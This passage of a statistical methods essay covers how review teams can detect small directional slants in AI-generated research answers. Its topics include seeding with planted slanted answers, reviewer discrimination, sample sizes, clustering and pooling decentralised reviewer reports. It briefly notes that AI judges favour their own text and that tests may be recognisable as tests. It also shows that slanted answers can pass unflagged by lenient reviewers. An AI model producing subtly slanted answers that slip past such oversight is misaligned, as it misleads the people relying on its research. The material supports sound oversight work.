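Two models can also share a blind spot by both overlooking an issue entirely. If neither checks whether a test was recognisable as a test, the reviewer will accept answers that ignore this problem as often as answers to which it doesn't apply. In Alharbi's experiment, neither model found any of the planted errors that reversed a trend, although the models came from different developers, so using a second developer's model doesn't guarantee an independent check. Using the same model adds another risk, because AI evaluators favour text they generated themselves, as shown in work by Panickssery and colleagues that Temkit cites.

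People can pick up biases from the system they review. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people did a medically themed image-classification task, first with biased AI recommendations and then without them, and carried the AI's bias into the later work. A reviewer who has used the answering system for months may have a different idea of neutral from one who has not. These findings make it plausible that reviewers share the answering system's slant, but none of them measures how large that shared slant would be in research answers.

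### Measuring one's own reviewers

Because published figures transfer poorly, a review team should measure *J* with its own questions and reviewers. It can do this by seeding, which means slipping answers of known slant into the ordinary workload.

The team starts with answers it has reason to consider fair. For each one, it makes a slanted version by a controlled edit, such as removing a caveat or strengthening a claim. People who will not take part in the review then score both versions for lean without knowing which is which. The average difference between the two scores, divided by the standard deviation of lean scores across ordinary answers, gives the size of the slant in the same units as *d*. The slanted versions should include leans in both directions and of at least two sizes.

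The next step is to check the seeds themselves. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test of AI judges in which a wrong setting cut many of the deliberately false answers to a few words. One judge picked the true answer only 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and it vanished once Ballı corrected the setting. Comparing the texts before and after a controlled edit can confirm that the edit changed what it should have. If a model writes the seeds freely, Ballı advises reading 15 to 20 of them by hand for each condition before calculating anything.

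The team then puts the seeds into the normal queue, unmarked and mixed with fair answers. Each reviewer should see only one version of an answer, and an AI reviewer should see each answer in a fresh context. The team must keep its seeds private because a published set soon loses its value as a test, as *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* points out about its own set of test errors.

Suppose reviewers flag 60 of 200 slanted answers and 30 of 200 fair ones. Then *J* = 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. If *h* and *f* are now the shares of slanted and fair answers flagged, and *n*ₛ and *n*_f are the numbers of each, the standard error is

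√[*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*ₛ + *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*_f] = 0.041.

A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.07 to 0.23. The formula treats the 400 reviews as independent. If several reviewers judge versions of the same answer, the team can instead resample whole questions with replacement many times and see how much *J* varies. It should calculate *J* separately for each direction of slant, and for each reviewer if there are enough seeds, since reviewers differ in strictness.

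The result applies only to slants of the size tested. The reviewers' *d*′ in this example was about 0.51. If the seeds leaned by one standard deviation and sensitivity is proportional to slant, a slant of 0.1 standard deviations gives a *d*′ of 0.051. At the same threshold, reviewers would then flag 16.2% of slanted answers and 15% of fair ones, so *J* would be only 0.012. Directly measuring a *J* that small would take more than 7,000 seeds of each kind to put it two standard errors above zero. The number of reviewed answers needed for a test of flags should be based on this smaller *J* rather than on 0.15.

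Seeding answers with a second size of slant checks the assumption that *J* is proportional to the size of the slant. If it is, these reviewers should have a *J* of about 0.07 for a slant of half a standard deviation. If their *J* is close to zero instead, they probably tolerate any slant below a certain size, and their *J* for a slant of 0.1 standard deviations may also be zero.

Seeds also test reviewers only on the kinds of slant somebody thought to plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* suggests weighting results by how often each kind of error occurs in real papers, but nobody knows those frequencies. The model that wrote the answers should not be the only source of seeds, because it is unlikely to produce a slant it can't recognise.

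## How many reviewed answers are needed

The simplest calculation of how many answers a team must review assumes favourable conditions: reviewers give every answer a lean score, an unbiased set would average exactly zero, the scores are independent, and the team runs one pooled test for a lean in a direction it chose beforehand. The team would need to review more answers if the zero point were uncertain, if there were several candidate directions, or if it repeated the test.

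### The basic formula

The average of *n* scores has a standard error of σ/√*n*. The test is positive for bias when the average is more than z_α standard errors above zero, where z_α depends on the false-alarm rate α. For a rate of 5%, z_α is 1.645, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre.

A standardised bias of *d* moves the centre of the possible averages from zero to *d*σ. For 80% power, this new centre must lie far enough above the test's threshold that 80% of the possible averages exceed it. That distance is 0.842 standard errors. Its symbol is z_β, where β is the 20% probability of missing the bias. The bias must therefore equal the two distances added together:

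*d*σ = (z_α + z_β) × σ/√*n*.

Cancelling σ and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (z_α + z_β)² / *d*².

With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the numerator is (1.645 + 0.842)², or 6.18. Detecting a bias of 0.1 then requires 618 answers, compared with the 400 that gave a power of 64%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% raises the requirement to 1,004, and also raising the power to 95% brings it to 1,577. The size of the bias matters more than either because it is squared, so detecting half the bias requires four times as many answers.

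| Standardised bias *d* | "Yes" rate, if unbiased answers give 50% | Answers needed | Surplus "yes" answers in that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 155 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 618 | 31 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 2,473 | 62 |
| 0.02 | 51% | about 15,500 | 155 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | about 61,800 | 309 |

Small biases deserve attention because they change more answers before a test is likely to detect them. The last column shows about 309 changed answers for a bias of 0.01, compared with about 6 for a bias of 0.5.

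In the research programme with 3,000 answers, the test would therefore detect a bias of 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time. The smallest bias it could detect with 80% power is about 0.045, equivalent to a "yes" rate of 52.3%. Detecting a bias of 0.02 with the same power would require about five times as many answers.

Reviewers' reading errors increase σ. If these errors vary as much as the answers do, detecting a bias of 0.1 takes 1,237 answers instead of 618.

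### Comparing two sets of answers

A team may not trust any score as neutral but may have a second set of answers that it considers unbiased. It can then test the difference between the two averages. Both averages contain random error, so the variance of their difference is 2σ²/*n* for sets of equal size, and the requirement becomes

*n* in each set = 2(z_α + z_β)² / *d*².

For a bias of 0.1, this means 1,237 answers in each set, or 2,473 in total. The total is four times the number needed for a test against a known zero. Putting the same questions to both sources can reduce the total, because a paired test removes the variation between questions.

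A published calculation provides a check on the formula. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared how chatbots behave in their consumer apps and through the interfaces that programmers use. They wanted 80% power to distinguish a 50% rate from a 57% rate, with a 5% false-alarm rate split between the two directions, so z_α is 1.960. Dividing the gap of 0.07 by a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.14. With that value, the formula gives 801 observations in each condition, while their software gave 796. A 57% rate has a standard deviation slightly below 0.5, and allowing for this gives exactly 796.

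The sets need not be equal. With *n*₁ reviewed answers and *n*₂ reference answers, the condition is

1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ = *d*² / (z_α + z_β)².

For a bias of 0.1 and a reference set of 10,000, the team needs 659 reviewed answers. With a reference set of 1,000, it needs 1,620. With a reference set of 618 or fewer, no number of reviewed answers is enough, because the error in the reference average alone is too large.

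### The cost of keeping only flags

Many review systems store only whether the reviewer flagged an answer. Suppose a reviewer flags every answer that scores more than *c* standard deviations above neutral. A small bias *d* raises the share of flagged answers by about φ(*c*) × *d*, where φ(*c*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *c*. The standard error of that share is √{Φ(*c*)[1 − Φ(*c*)]/*n*}.

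Dividing the rise by its standard error and squaring the result measures how much evidence the flags provide. The same calculation for full lean scores gives *nd*². The ratio of the two is the relative efficiency of flags:

relative efficiency = φ(*c*)² / {Φ(*c*)[1 − Φ(*c*)]}.

An efficiency of 0.5 means a team needs twice as many flag-only reviews as scored ones. The table applies this to a bias of 0.1, again with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Its last column uses the actual flag rates instead of the small-bias approximation.

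| Flagging threshold *c* | Relative efficiency | Answers needed, approximation | Answers needed, actual flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 970 | 970 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1,410 | 1,330 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 4,720 | 4,180 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 42,400 | 35,100 |

At high thresholds, the approximation overestimates how many reviewed answers are needed. The bell curve is higher just below the threshold than at it, so the bias pushes a larger share of answers across the threshold than φ(*c*) × *d*. The error grows with the bias. For a bias of 0.5 and a threshold of 2, the approximation gives 189 answers, while the actual flag rates give 107.

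In the 3,000-answer programme, the test would almost always detect a bias of 0.1 if reviewers keep full scores, but it has about 70% power if they keep only flags at a threshold of 2.

The efficiency formula appears in work on sensors that can transmit very little data. Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, asked how precisely one can estimate an average when each observer sends only one yes/no message about one observation. For a bell curve, they proved that the best possible scheme needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many observations as full measurements would. The inverse of this ratio is the 0.64 in the table's first row. Observers reach this efficiency only if they place their threshold at the true average, which they don't know at the outset. A fixed threshold two or more standard deviations away has an efficiency below 0.15. Kipnis and Duchi also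 showed that observers can reach 0.64 by adjusting the threshold once, to a rough average estimated from an early batch.

Their results concern estimation, and they note that testing differs. Testing for a slight bias is easier in one respect, because the middle is already known from the reference and a slight bias hardly moves it. Reviewers can therefore use the best threshold from the start by recording which side each answer leans towards. Ordinary flags can't replace this record, because a reviewer with a threshold of zero would flag half of a perfectly fair set.

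If reviewers mark each answer as reassuring, neutral or alarming, with the boundaries about 0.6 standard deviations either side of zero, the efficiency rises to 0.81 and detecting a bias of 0.1 requires about 760 answers. If they instead flag extreme answers on both sides at a threshold of 2 and don't record the direction, detecting the same bias would require about 230,000 answers. Halving the bias would multiply that number by about sixteen.

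### When reviewers only say "slanted" or "fair"

Reviewers who sort answers into slanted and fair also make mistakes, which dilute the evidence further. Let *f* be the share of fair answers they call slanted, and *s* the share of answers that really are slanted. They will then call a share

*f* + *J* × *s*

of all answers slanted, where *J* is reviewer discrimination. If an unbiased set would contain no slanted answers, the bias raises the flag rate by only *J* × *s*, and the number needed is approximately

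*n* = (z_α + z_β)² × *f*(1 − *f*) / (*J*² × *s*²).

The number of answers needed therefore grows roughly as 1/*J*². The relationship is approximate because a change in *J* usually comes with a change in *f*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula with the same 1/*J*² factor for estimates corrected for a judge's errors.

Suppose 10% of the answers are slanted and reviewers wrongly flag 15% of fair ones. A test with 80% power then requires about 920 answers if *J* is 0.30, 3,600 if *J* is 0.15, and 31,800 if *J* is 0.05.

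In the seeding example, *J* was 0.15 for the seeds but about 0.012 for a lean of 0.1. If every answer leans by 0.1, a test of those reviewers' flags needs about 5,500 answers, whereas using *J* = 0.15 would give 42. The same reviewers would need about 2,400 answers if they wrote down their lean scores.

*J* can also depend on who wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. One judge had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, a difference that would change the required sample about sixteenfold. In one case, applying one model's error rates to both models reversed which model appeared more accurate. A team should therefore measure *J* on answers from the system it is reviewing.

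The false-flag rate *f* needs equally careful measurement, because uncertainty about it can dominate the uncertainty in the corrected estimate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives a medical example. Of 225 pregnant participants in a health study, 5.3% tested positive for HIV with a rapid test, and correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of its variance came from uncertainty about the test's false-positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

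Too few seeds can also hide a small bias. With 200 fair seeds, the standard error of a 15% false-flag rate is 2.5 percentage points. A bias that makes 10% of answers slanted would raise the flag rate by only 1.5 points if *J* is 0.15. Reviewing more answers would not reduce the standard error from the seeds, so the team would need at least 3,500 fair seeds.

Paying for careful judgements of fewer answers may work better. Chen, Lu and colleagues analyse a method that starts from a small sample with trusted labels and uses cheap verdicts on the remaining answers only to refine the estimate. The best weight for the cheap verdicts falls as *J* falls, so a poor reviewer does little harm but also little good. With a *J* of 0.15 and the other figures unchanged, unlimited cheap reviews would reduce the variance by only 1.5% compared with the trusted labels alone.

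### Answers that share a research thread

Answers from the same research thread may share a dataset, a proxy or an early decision, so they tend to lean in the same direction. A thread of 20 answers therefore provides less evidence about the AI system's general tendency than 20 unrelated answers.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the correlation between the scores of two answers from the same thread, or equivalently the share of the total variance that lies between threads. If each thread contains *m* answers, the variance of the overall average is larger than the independent formula gives by a factor known as the design effect:

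design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

In the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, the 1 is an answer's own variance, and the (*m* − 1)ρ comes from its correlation with the other *m* − 1 answers in the thread. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect.

Suppose the 3,000 answers come from 150 threads of 20, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 2.9, so the answers are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones. Power against a bias of 0.1 falls from near certainty to 94%. If the answers come from 30 threads of 100 instead, the design effect is 10.9, the effective sample size is 275 and the power is about 51%.

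More answers from the same 30 threads would hardly help. However long the threads grow, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of threads divided by ρ, which is 300 here. Detecting a bias of 0.1 requires an effective sample size of 618, so the programme needs at least 62 threads, however many answers each one contains.

Even a weak correlation between scores in the same group reduces the effective sample size substantially when groups are large. In Temkit's experiment on earlier verdicts in a conversation, scores for the same test item had a correlation of only 0.066, but each item had about 133 scores. His 8,387 scores therefore provided about as much information as 870 independent scores.

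The size of ρ for research threads is unknown. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. AI benchmarks show a wider range. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimates a ρ of about 0.74 for variants of the same school mathematics problem and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. Two answers that apply one proxy to slightly different models may have a ρ near that of the mathematics variants, while answers that share only a broad topic are probably closer to the programming tasks.

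Ignoring the grouping can make confidence intervals much too narrow. In Qiu's mathematics results, the standard deviation of a model's score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent had about the same width in both cases. With ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

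A team can estimate ρ from a pilot or from similar earlier work. On the programming tasks, Qiu used ten earlier systems' results to predict how much grouping would raise the standard deviation for a typical new system. The predictions were usually within 3% when the tasks came from at least two repositories. A common alternative, resampling whole groups from the reviewed data, worked badly when there were few groups. With tasks from only two repositories, its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time.

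The design effect matters more for identifying the cause of a lean than for establishing that one exists. A team that scores all 3,000 answers knows their average lean, apart from reviewers' errors. But to attribute that lean to the AI system rather than the particular mix of threads, the team must allow for the possibility that an unbiased system would have produced a similar average on those threads by chance.

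### Sample sizes in an essay-scoring study

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) measured how many essays it took to reveal a directional bias in model grading. They had five open-weight models grade essays from three collections that already had human scores, then subtracted the human score from the model's score for each essay. They started with 5 essays and added 5 at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the average difference excluded zero. They did this for 200 combinations of model, scoring trait, prompt and part of the collection.

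| Collection | Combinations | Median essays needed | 90th percentile | Largest number needed | Bias never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 20 | 10 | 176 | 1,460 | 0 |
| ELLIPSE | 120 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0 |
| DREsS | 60 | 5 | 176 | 650 | 2 |

The medians are low because most of the biases were large. On ELLIPSE, the models marked essays an average of about one point too low on a 1-to-5 scale. That is closer to the bias in the first row of the sample-size table than to one that a research programme might overlook.

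Two results for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, are more useful for planning. With a short prompt, it scored ASAP 2.0 essays 0.39 points too low on a six-point scale, and 20 essays were enough to detect the bias. With detailed guidelines, the bias shrank to 0.05 points, and detecting it took 515 essays in one part of ASAP 2.0 and 1,460 in the other.

The formula gives numbers of the same order of magnitude. The agreement statistics that Kucia and colleagues report imply that the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.8 with the short prompt and 0.86 with the guidelines, so *d* was about 0.49 and 0.06, respectively. A 95% interval has an even chance of excluding zero when *n* is 1.96²/*d*², which is about 16 essays with the short prompt and 1,100 with the guidelines. Detecting the same biases with 80% power would require about 33 and 2,300 essays.

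Those larger figures are safer to rely on. Kucia and colleagues checked the interval repeatedly and stopped the first time it excluded zero, so some of their detections probably came early by luck.

In 2 of the 200 combinations, the interval still included zero after the researchers had used every essay. One was Llama 3.1 70B's score for content in a part of DREsS with 6,508 essays. With that many essays, the interval probably extended only about 0.02 points on either side of its centre, so a bias of more than 0.05 points is unlikely. The same result after 50 essays would not have ruled out a bias ten times as large.

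### What a clean record rules out

Suppose reviewers classify 500 answers to near-even questions, and exactly 250 are "yes". The standard error of the "yes" rate is √(0.25/500), or 2.24 percentage points, and a one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.645 standard errors above the observed rate. The answers could therefore still have a tilt of about 3.7 points towards "yes", which would change about 370 of every 10,000 answers.

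This is the best case, since a record can pass the test without being balanced. A record with 265 "yes" answers out of 500, or 53%, passes because the threshold is just above 268. But the upper limit is now 56.7%, so passing is compatible with a tilt of almost seven points.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a null result of this kind. It looked for signs that biases in AI forecasts had spread to human forecasters. Its estimate from 179 questions was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073. The test had only 23% power to detect an effect of the estimated size, and the interval includes effects three times as large. The paper suggests that about 500 questions would give 80% power. But if the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it usually does, the published figures imply that about 1,300 would be needed.

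A record with no flags can rule out even less. If reviewers accept all 500 answers, the upper limit on the flag rate is 0.6%, because a rate that high would produce no flags 5% of the time. For reviewers with a threshold of 3 standard deviations, a 0.6% flag rate corresponds to a bias of about 0.49 standard deviations, or a "yes" rate of about 74% in the yes/no version. Counting the "yes" answers among the same 500 can exclude a tilt of 4 points, while looking at the flags alone can exclude only a tilt of about 24 points.

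Poor detection further raises the upper limit on the defect rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge that checked transaction agents' conversations flagged nothing in a batch where human review confirmed 23 defects. The paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate is uninformative about the true defect rate. This conclusion is a little too strong when the judge's detection rate is known. If a judge catches 20% of defective items, finding no flags in 500 items puts the defect rate below about 3%. The paper could not make this calculation because its figure of roughly one in five counted patterns of defect, not individual conversation turns. For slanted answers that reviewers would always accept, the detection rate is zero, so finding no flags sets no upper limit on how common they are.

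A team that wants evidence of fairness should presume that the answers are too biased until the results show otherwise. Before looking at the results, it sets the largest bias it could tolerate. It concludes that the actual bias is smaller only if the upper confidence limit falls below that maximum. The false-alarm rate is then the probability of clearing a set of answers whose bias equals the maximum.

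If the team will tolerate a tilt of up to 5 points (*d* = 0.1), the record with 265 "yes" answers fails because its upper limit is 6.7 points. A set of 500 answers passes only if 256 or fewer are "yes", and an unbiased system would pass about 72% of the time.

The basic formula also gives the sample size for this test if *d* is the gap between the tolerated bias and the true bias. With a tolerated bias of 0.1 and a true bias of zero, 618 answers give an 80% chance of passing. If the true bias is 0.05, the gap is half as large and the same chance requires 2,473 answers. A team that wants to exclude a bias of 0.1 in both directions needs about 856 answers even if the system is unbiased, because the system must pass the test in each direction.

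With a large enough sample, the two kinds of test can seem to disagree. If 50.8% of 20,000 independent answers are "yes", the usual test detects a bias. But the upper limit is 51.4%, so the tilt is also well below the 5 points the team was willing to tolerate. Both results are correct, and the team can accept the answers if it had good reasons for choosing 5 points. At the upper limit, though, the bias would have changed about 280 of the 20,000 answers.

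## Dividing the review among many reviewers

A pooled test needs someone to combine every lean score in one calculation. In many review systems, nobody does this. Each reviewer judges a share of the answers and reports back only if something looks wrong. The scores still contain the same evidence, but most of it never reaches anyone who could use it.

### Separate tests on the same scores

In the running example, 30 reviewers each score 100 of the 3,000 answers. If they all use the scale the same way, a pooled test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the bias of 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time.

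One reviewer's average of 100 scores has a standard error of 0.1, so the bias is only one standard error above zero. That reviewer's test detects bias only if the average is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero, so its power is Φ(1 − 1.645), or 26%.

Thirty reviewers have thirty chances to notice the bias, but they also have thirty chances to raise a false alarm. If each tests at a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will report a bias in 79% of unbiased sets. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each reviewer then needs an average 2.94 standard errors above zero, which a bias of 0.1 produces only 2.65% of the time. The chance that any of the 30 raises an alarm is

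1 − (1 − 0.0265)³⁰ = 55%.

Dividing the work among more reviewers makes the bias harder to detect. If 300 reviewers score 10 answers each and correct for 300 tests, the chance that at least one of them raises an alarm falls to about 15%.

Without the correction, each reviewer has a 5% false-alarm rate, and about 8 of the 30 would report a bias. That is strong evidence of bias, because an unbiased set would produce only 1.5 such reports on average. A team that went by the majority would wrongly conclude that the answers are fair, since the other 22 reviewers would not report a bias.

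### Recovering the pooled result

The team can avoid this loss without the original scores. Each reviewer divides their average by its standard error and reports the result, *z*. The centre adds the 30 values of *z* and divides the sum by √30. If all reviewers have the same number of answers, this gives the same test as pooling the scores. If the numbers differ, the centre should weight each *z* by the square root of that reviewer's number of answers.

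This is Stouffer's method. *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (Vuursteen, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2023) analyses it along with several others, some of which use p-values. A reviewer's p-value is the probability that unbiased answers would give an average at least as high as the one observed. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values, and in the running example its power is also above 99%. Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value. It is nearly the same as testing separately with a correction, so its power is about 55%.

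Vuursteen and colleagues note that no method of combining reports is best against every kind of bias. Adding up all the reports works well when every reviewer's answers lean slightly, but taking the smallest p-value works better when one reviewer's answers lean strongly and the rest do not.

Even a count of alarms recovers most of the power. Suppose each reviewer tests at the 5% significance level and the centre reports a bias if at least five of the 30 raise an alarm. The centre would then report a bias 1.6% of the time for an unbiased set and 92% of the time for the biased set. This works only if the centre knows how many reviewers raised no alarm.

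### Reviewers who each send one bit

Engineers have studied this problem as decentralised detection since the early 1980s. Many sensors each observe something and send a short message to a fusion centre, which decides between two or more hypotheses. In a review, each reviewer is a sensor, and whoever compiles the reports is the fusion centre.

Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection* surveys the theory. Its main results assume that the sensors' observations are independent under each hypothesis. With two hypotheses and the goal of minimising the centre's errors, each sensor, here a reviewer, can then use a threshold rule. It calculates how much more probable its observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, and its message depends only on which side of a threshold that ratio falls. If the observations follow bell curves with the same spread under both hypotheses, the rule compares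 the reviewer's average with a fixed number. *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues, 2025) filled a gap in the theory by proving that a best set of such rules exists.

If identical sensors use the same threshold and send one bit each, the centre can decide as well from the number of 1s as from the individual bits. With *N* sensors, its probability of error is at most α*e*^(−β*N*) for some positive constants α and β, so error falls exponentially as *N* grows. A common threshold is not always best with a few sensors, but with many it performs almost as well as the best set of thresholds. Tsitsiklis reports that it gives good results with as few as about ten sensors.

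The reviewer threshold that works best for the centre can produce messages that would be poor verdicts on their own. In the running example, each reviewer could report only whether their average is above zero. This would be useless as a verdict on bias, because half of all reviewers with unbiased answers would say "yes". But the centre can report a bias when at least 20 of the 30 reviewers say "yes", which happens 4.9% of the time in an unbiased set and 99.5% of the time in the biased one. When each reviewer gave a cautious verdict instead, the centre detected the bias only 92% of the time.

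One-bit reports still lose information, and Zhu and Chen (2016) note in *Distributed Detection in Ad Hoc Networks Through Quantized Consensus* that error usually falls more slowly than it would if the centre had all the data. With 100 answers per reviewer and the best threshold, each extra reviewer multiplies the error probability by about 0.92 in the long run, compared with 0.88 if reviewers send their averages. One-bit reports therefore require about 1.6 times as many reviewers to reach the same small error.

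#### Chains of reviewers

In some organisations with no centre, each reviewer reads some answers, sees the previous reviewer's verdict, and passes a new verdict to the next. Tsitsiklis shows that if each verdict is one bit and no single observation can shift the odds by more than a fixed factor, the last reviewer's probability of error stays above some positive level however long the chain is. Yes/no answers meet the condition on the odds. In the yes/no version of the running example, a "yes" multiplies the odds of bias by 1.1 and a "no" multiplies them by 0.9, so even a batch of 100 answers has a limited effect. With bell-curve scores, the probability of error can approach zero, but in general much more slowly than with a centre.

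A chain of reviewers does badly because each verdict passes on almost nothing of what earlier reviewers learned. Reviewers without a centre can do much better if they keep exchanging messages. Zhu and Chen had each member of a network repeatedly send one bit to its neighbours until the network agreed on an estimate of the average evidence. As the network grows, the error can fall as fast as it would if one person held all the data.

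When there is a centre, a review team loses little by hiding earlier verdicts from reviewers, and it avoids the shift that Temkit found when AI judges could see them. Tay (2011), in *The Value of Feedback in Decentralized Detection*, studied several arrangements in which sensors receive earlier messages before sending their own. With many sensors, seeing earlier messages did not make error fall any faster as long as the centre kept every message. It could help if the centre kept only a one-bit summary of an early group's messages, but that arrangement was still worse than keeping everything.

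#### Assumptions that a review team may break

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Answers from one research thread resemble each other, and reviewers may share a blind spot, so 30 reports can contain much less evidence than 30 independent ones. Dependence also makes the rules hard to design. Tsitsiklis shows that finding the best rules is NP-complete even for two sensors that send one bit each, so an efficient general method almost certainly doesn't exist. Sanjari and colleagues report that the literature still has no general practical solution.

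The error also falls exponentially only if the reviewers' messages occur at different frequencies in biased and unbiased sets of answers. Reviewers who accept any defensible answer do not meet this condition. Finally, the theory assumes a centre that receives every message and knows how often each would occur without bias. A manager who receives only the flagged answers is not such a centre, because the manager never sees how many answers passed.

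### When the direction is unknown

A team that doesn't know which way the answers lean can run a two-sided pooled test, which in the running example still has power above 99.9%. Pooling works less well if reviewers drop the direction of their results before anyone combines them, either by reporting only a two-sided p-value or by reporting *z*² instead of *z*.

Suppose the centre adds up the 30 values of *z*². In an unbiased set, the total averages 30 with a standard deviation of about 8. The bias adds 30 to that average, which gives the test a power of about 90%. With 300 reviewers of 10 answers each, the unbiased total averages 300 with a standard deviation of about 24. The bias still adds 30, so power falls to about 33%. Squaring prevents the reviewers' random errors from cancelling, so every additional reviewer adds noise to the total.

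Vuursteen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for *m* trials with the same number of observations. Pooling the data from all *m* trials reduces the smallest detectable squared shift by a factor of *m* compared with one trial, while combining statistics that ignore direction reduces it by a factor of only √*m*.

Their analysis also covers shifts in several dimensions at once, as when answers lean differently on different topics. Suppose the 3,000 answers are split equally among ten topics, and lean by 0.1 towards the reassuring side on five topics and by 0.1 towards the alarming side on the other five. These leans cancel in the overall average, so the ordinary pooled test can't detect them. If the centre averages each topic across all 30 reviewers, then squares and adds the ten standardised averages, it detects the pattern about 98% of the time. If each reviewer squares and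 adds their own ten topic averages and sends the centre only the total, power is again only about 33%.

In that second arrangement, each reviewer sends one number to summarise ten. Vuursteen and colleagues show that when the number of trials is small compared with the square of the number of dimensions, no reasonable way of combining one number per trial gains more than the factor of √*m*. With more trials than that, it helps to assign each trial one dimension and report a signed result for it. When trials outnumber dimensions, it also helps to choose one random combination of the dimensions in advance and report every trial's result along it.

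They tested these methods in simulations with 20 trials. Adding up direction-free statistics beat a single trial at every number of dimensions they plotted, from 2 to 20, but did much worse than pooling the data. Uncoordinated signed reports did better than direction-free ones with two dimensions, but worse with 10 or 20. A review team can usually do something simpler and have each reviewer send ten signed averages instead of one number.

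One-bit reports also work when the direction is unknown. *Optimal high-dimensional and nonparametric distributed testing under communication constraints* (2022) finds that even one bit from each machine allows a test that beats the best test on any single machine's data. *One-bit Decentralized Detection with a Rao Test for Multisensor Fusion* (Ciuonzo, Papa and colleagues, 2013) studies a shift of unknown size and sign in a single quantity. When the observations follow a bell curve, the best threshold for a weak shift is zero, as it is when the direction is known. The centre then checks whether the share of observations above zero differs from a half in either direction.

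Ciuonzo and colleagues also calculated how much evidence is lost when bits arrive reversed. If a share *p* of them are reversed at random, the evidence is multiplied by (1 − 2*p*)². A review in which 10% of the direction marks are wrong therefore yields as much evidence as an error-free one with 64% as many answers. If 20% are wrong, the figure is 36%.

A team may want to decide whether answers have a reassuring lean, an alarming lean or no lean. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, proves that with *M* hypotheses and many identical sensors, it is enough to divide the sensors into *M*(*M* − 1)/2 groups, each with its own rule. With three possible conclusions, the team therefore needs at most three groups of reviewers.

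### Reviewers who differ in strictness

Reviewers differ in strictness, a constant tendency to score answers higher or lower than other reviewers do. Having a reviewer score more answers does not reduce this tendency, because it affects all of that reviewer's scores in the same way.

Let τ be the standard deviation of strictness across reviewers, and suppose that strictness averages zero over the people who might have done the review. If *K* reviewers score *n* answers in equal shares, then

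variance of the overall average = σ²/*n* + τ²/*K*.

The first term shrinks with more answers, but the second shrinks only with more reviewers. The table uses the 3,000 answers of the running example, with σ = 1, τ = 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. All the tests allow for strictness, and the separate tests also correct for the number of tests.

| Reviewers | Answers each | Standard error of overall average | Power, pooled test | Power, separate tests |
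|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.20 | 13% | 13% |
| 30 | 100 | 0.041 | 79% | 18% |
| 300 | 10 | 0.022 | 99.9% | 13% |

A single reviewer who scored every answer would have near-perfect power if reviewers had no personal tendency to score too high or too low. Because they do, the reviewer can't tell a bias of 0.1 from a habit of scoring 0.1 too high. Dividing the answers among 300 reviewers solves this problem if their scores are pooled, because their habits largely cancel out. If the scores stay separate, each reviewer still has a personal habit and has also scored very few answers.

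A team that ignores reviewer strictness would raise too many false alarms. It would assume a standard error of 0.018 in every row and report a bias whenever the average exceeded 0.030. An unbiased set would exceed that threshold 23% of the time with 30 reviewers and 44% of the time with one, instead of 5%.

Treating each reviewer's average as one data point is an easy way to get the right standard error. The standard deviation of the 30 averages, divided by √30, includes both sources of variation. A *t*-test on those averages has a power of about 77% in this example, slightly below the table's 79% because the test estimates the variation from only 30 numbers.

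Having the 30 reviewers score more answers soon stops helping, because the standard error cannot fall below 0.2/√30, or 0.037, which limits power against a bias of 0.1 to 86%. The team needs at least 25 reviewers to reach 80% power, however many answers each one scores.

Reviewers count as separate only if their strictness differs. If a team runs one AI model in 300 separate sessions, the sessions probably all share the same strictness and count as one reviewer. Three different models would give a standard error of about 0.12, which is still larger than the bias of 0.1. Averaging also doesn't remove a tendency that all the reviewers share. If every reviewer scored 0.1 too low, the biased answers would average exactly zero.

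### Assigning answers to reviewers

If reviewers choose which answers to review, the effect of a reviewer's strictness can be confused with the effect of the subject. Suppose one person reviews all the answers about honesty tests and gives them an average score of 0.3. Either those answers lean or that reviewer scores generously, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Random assignment separates the two effects by giving every reviewer a similar mix of answers.

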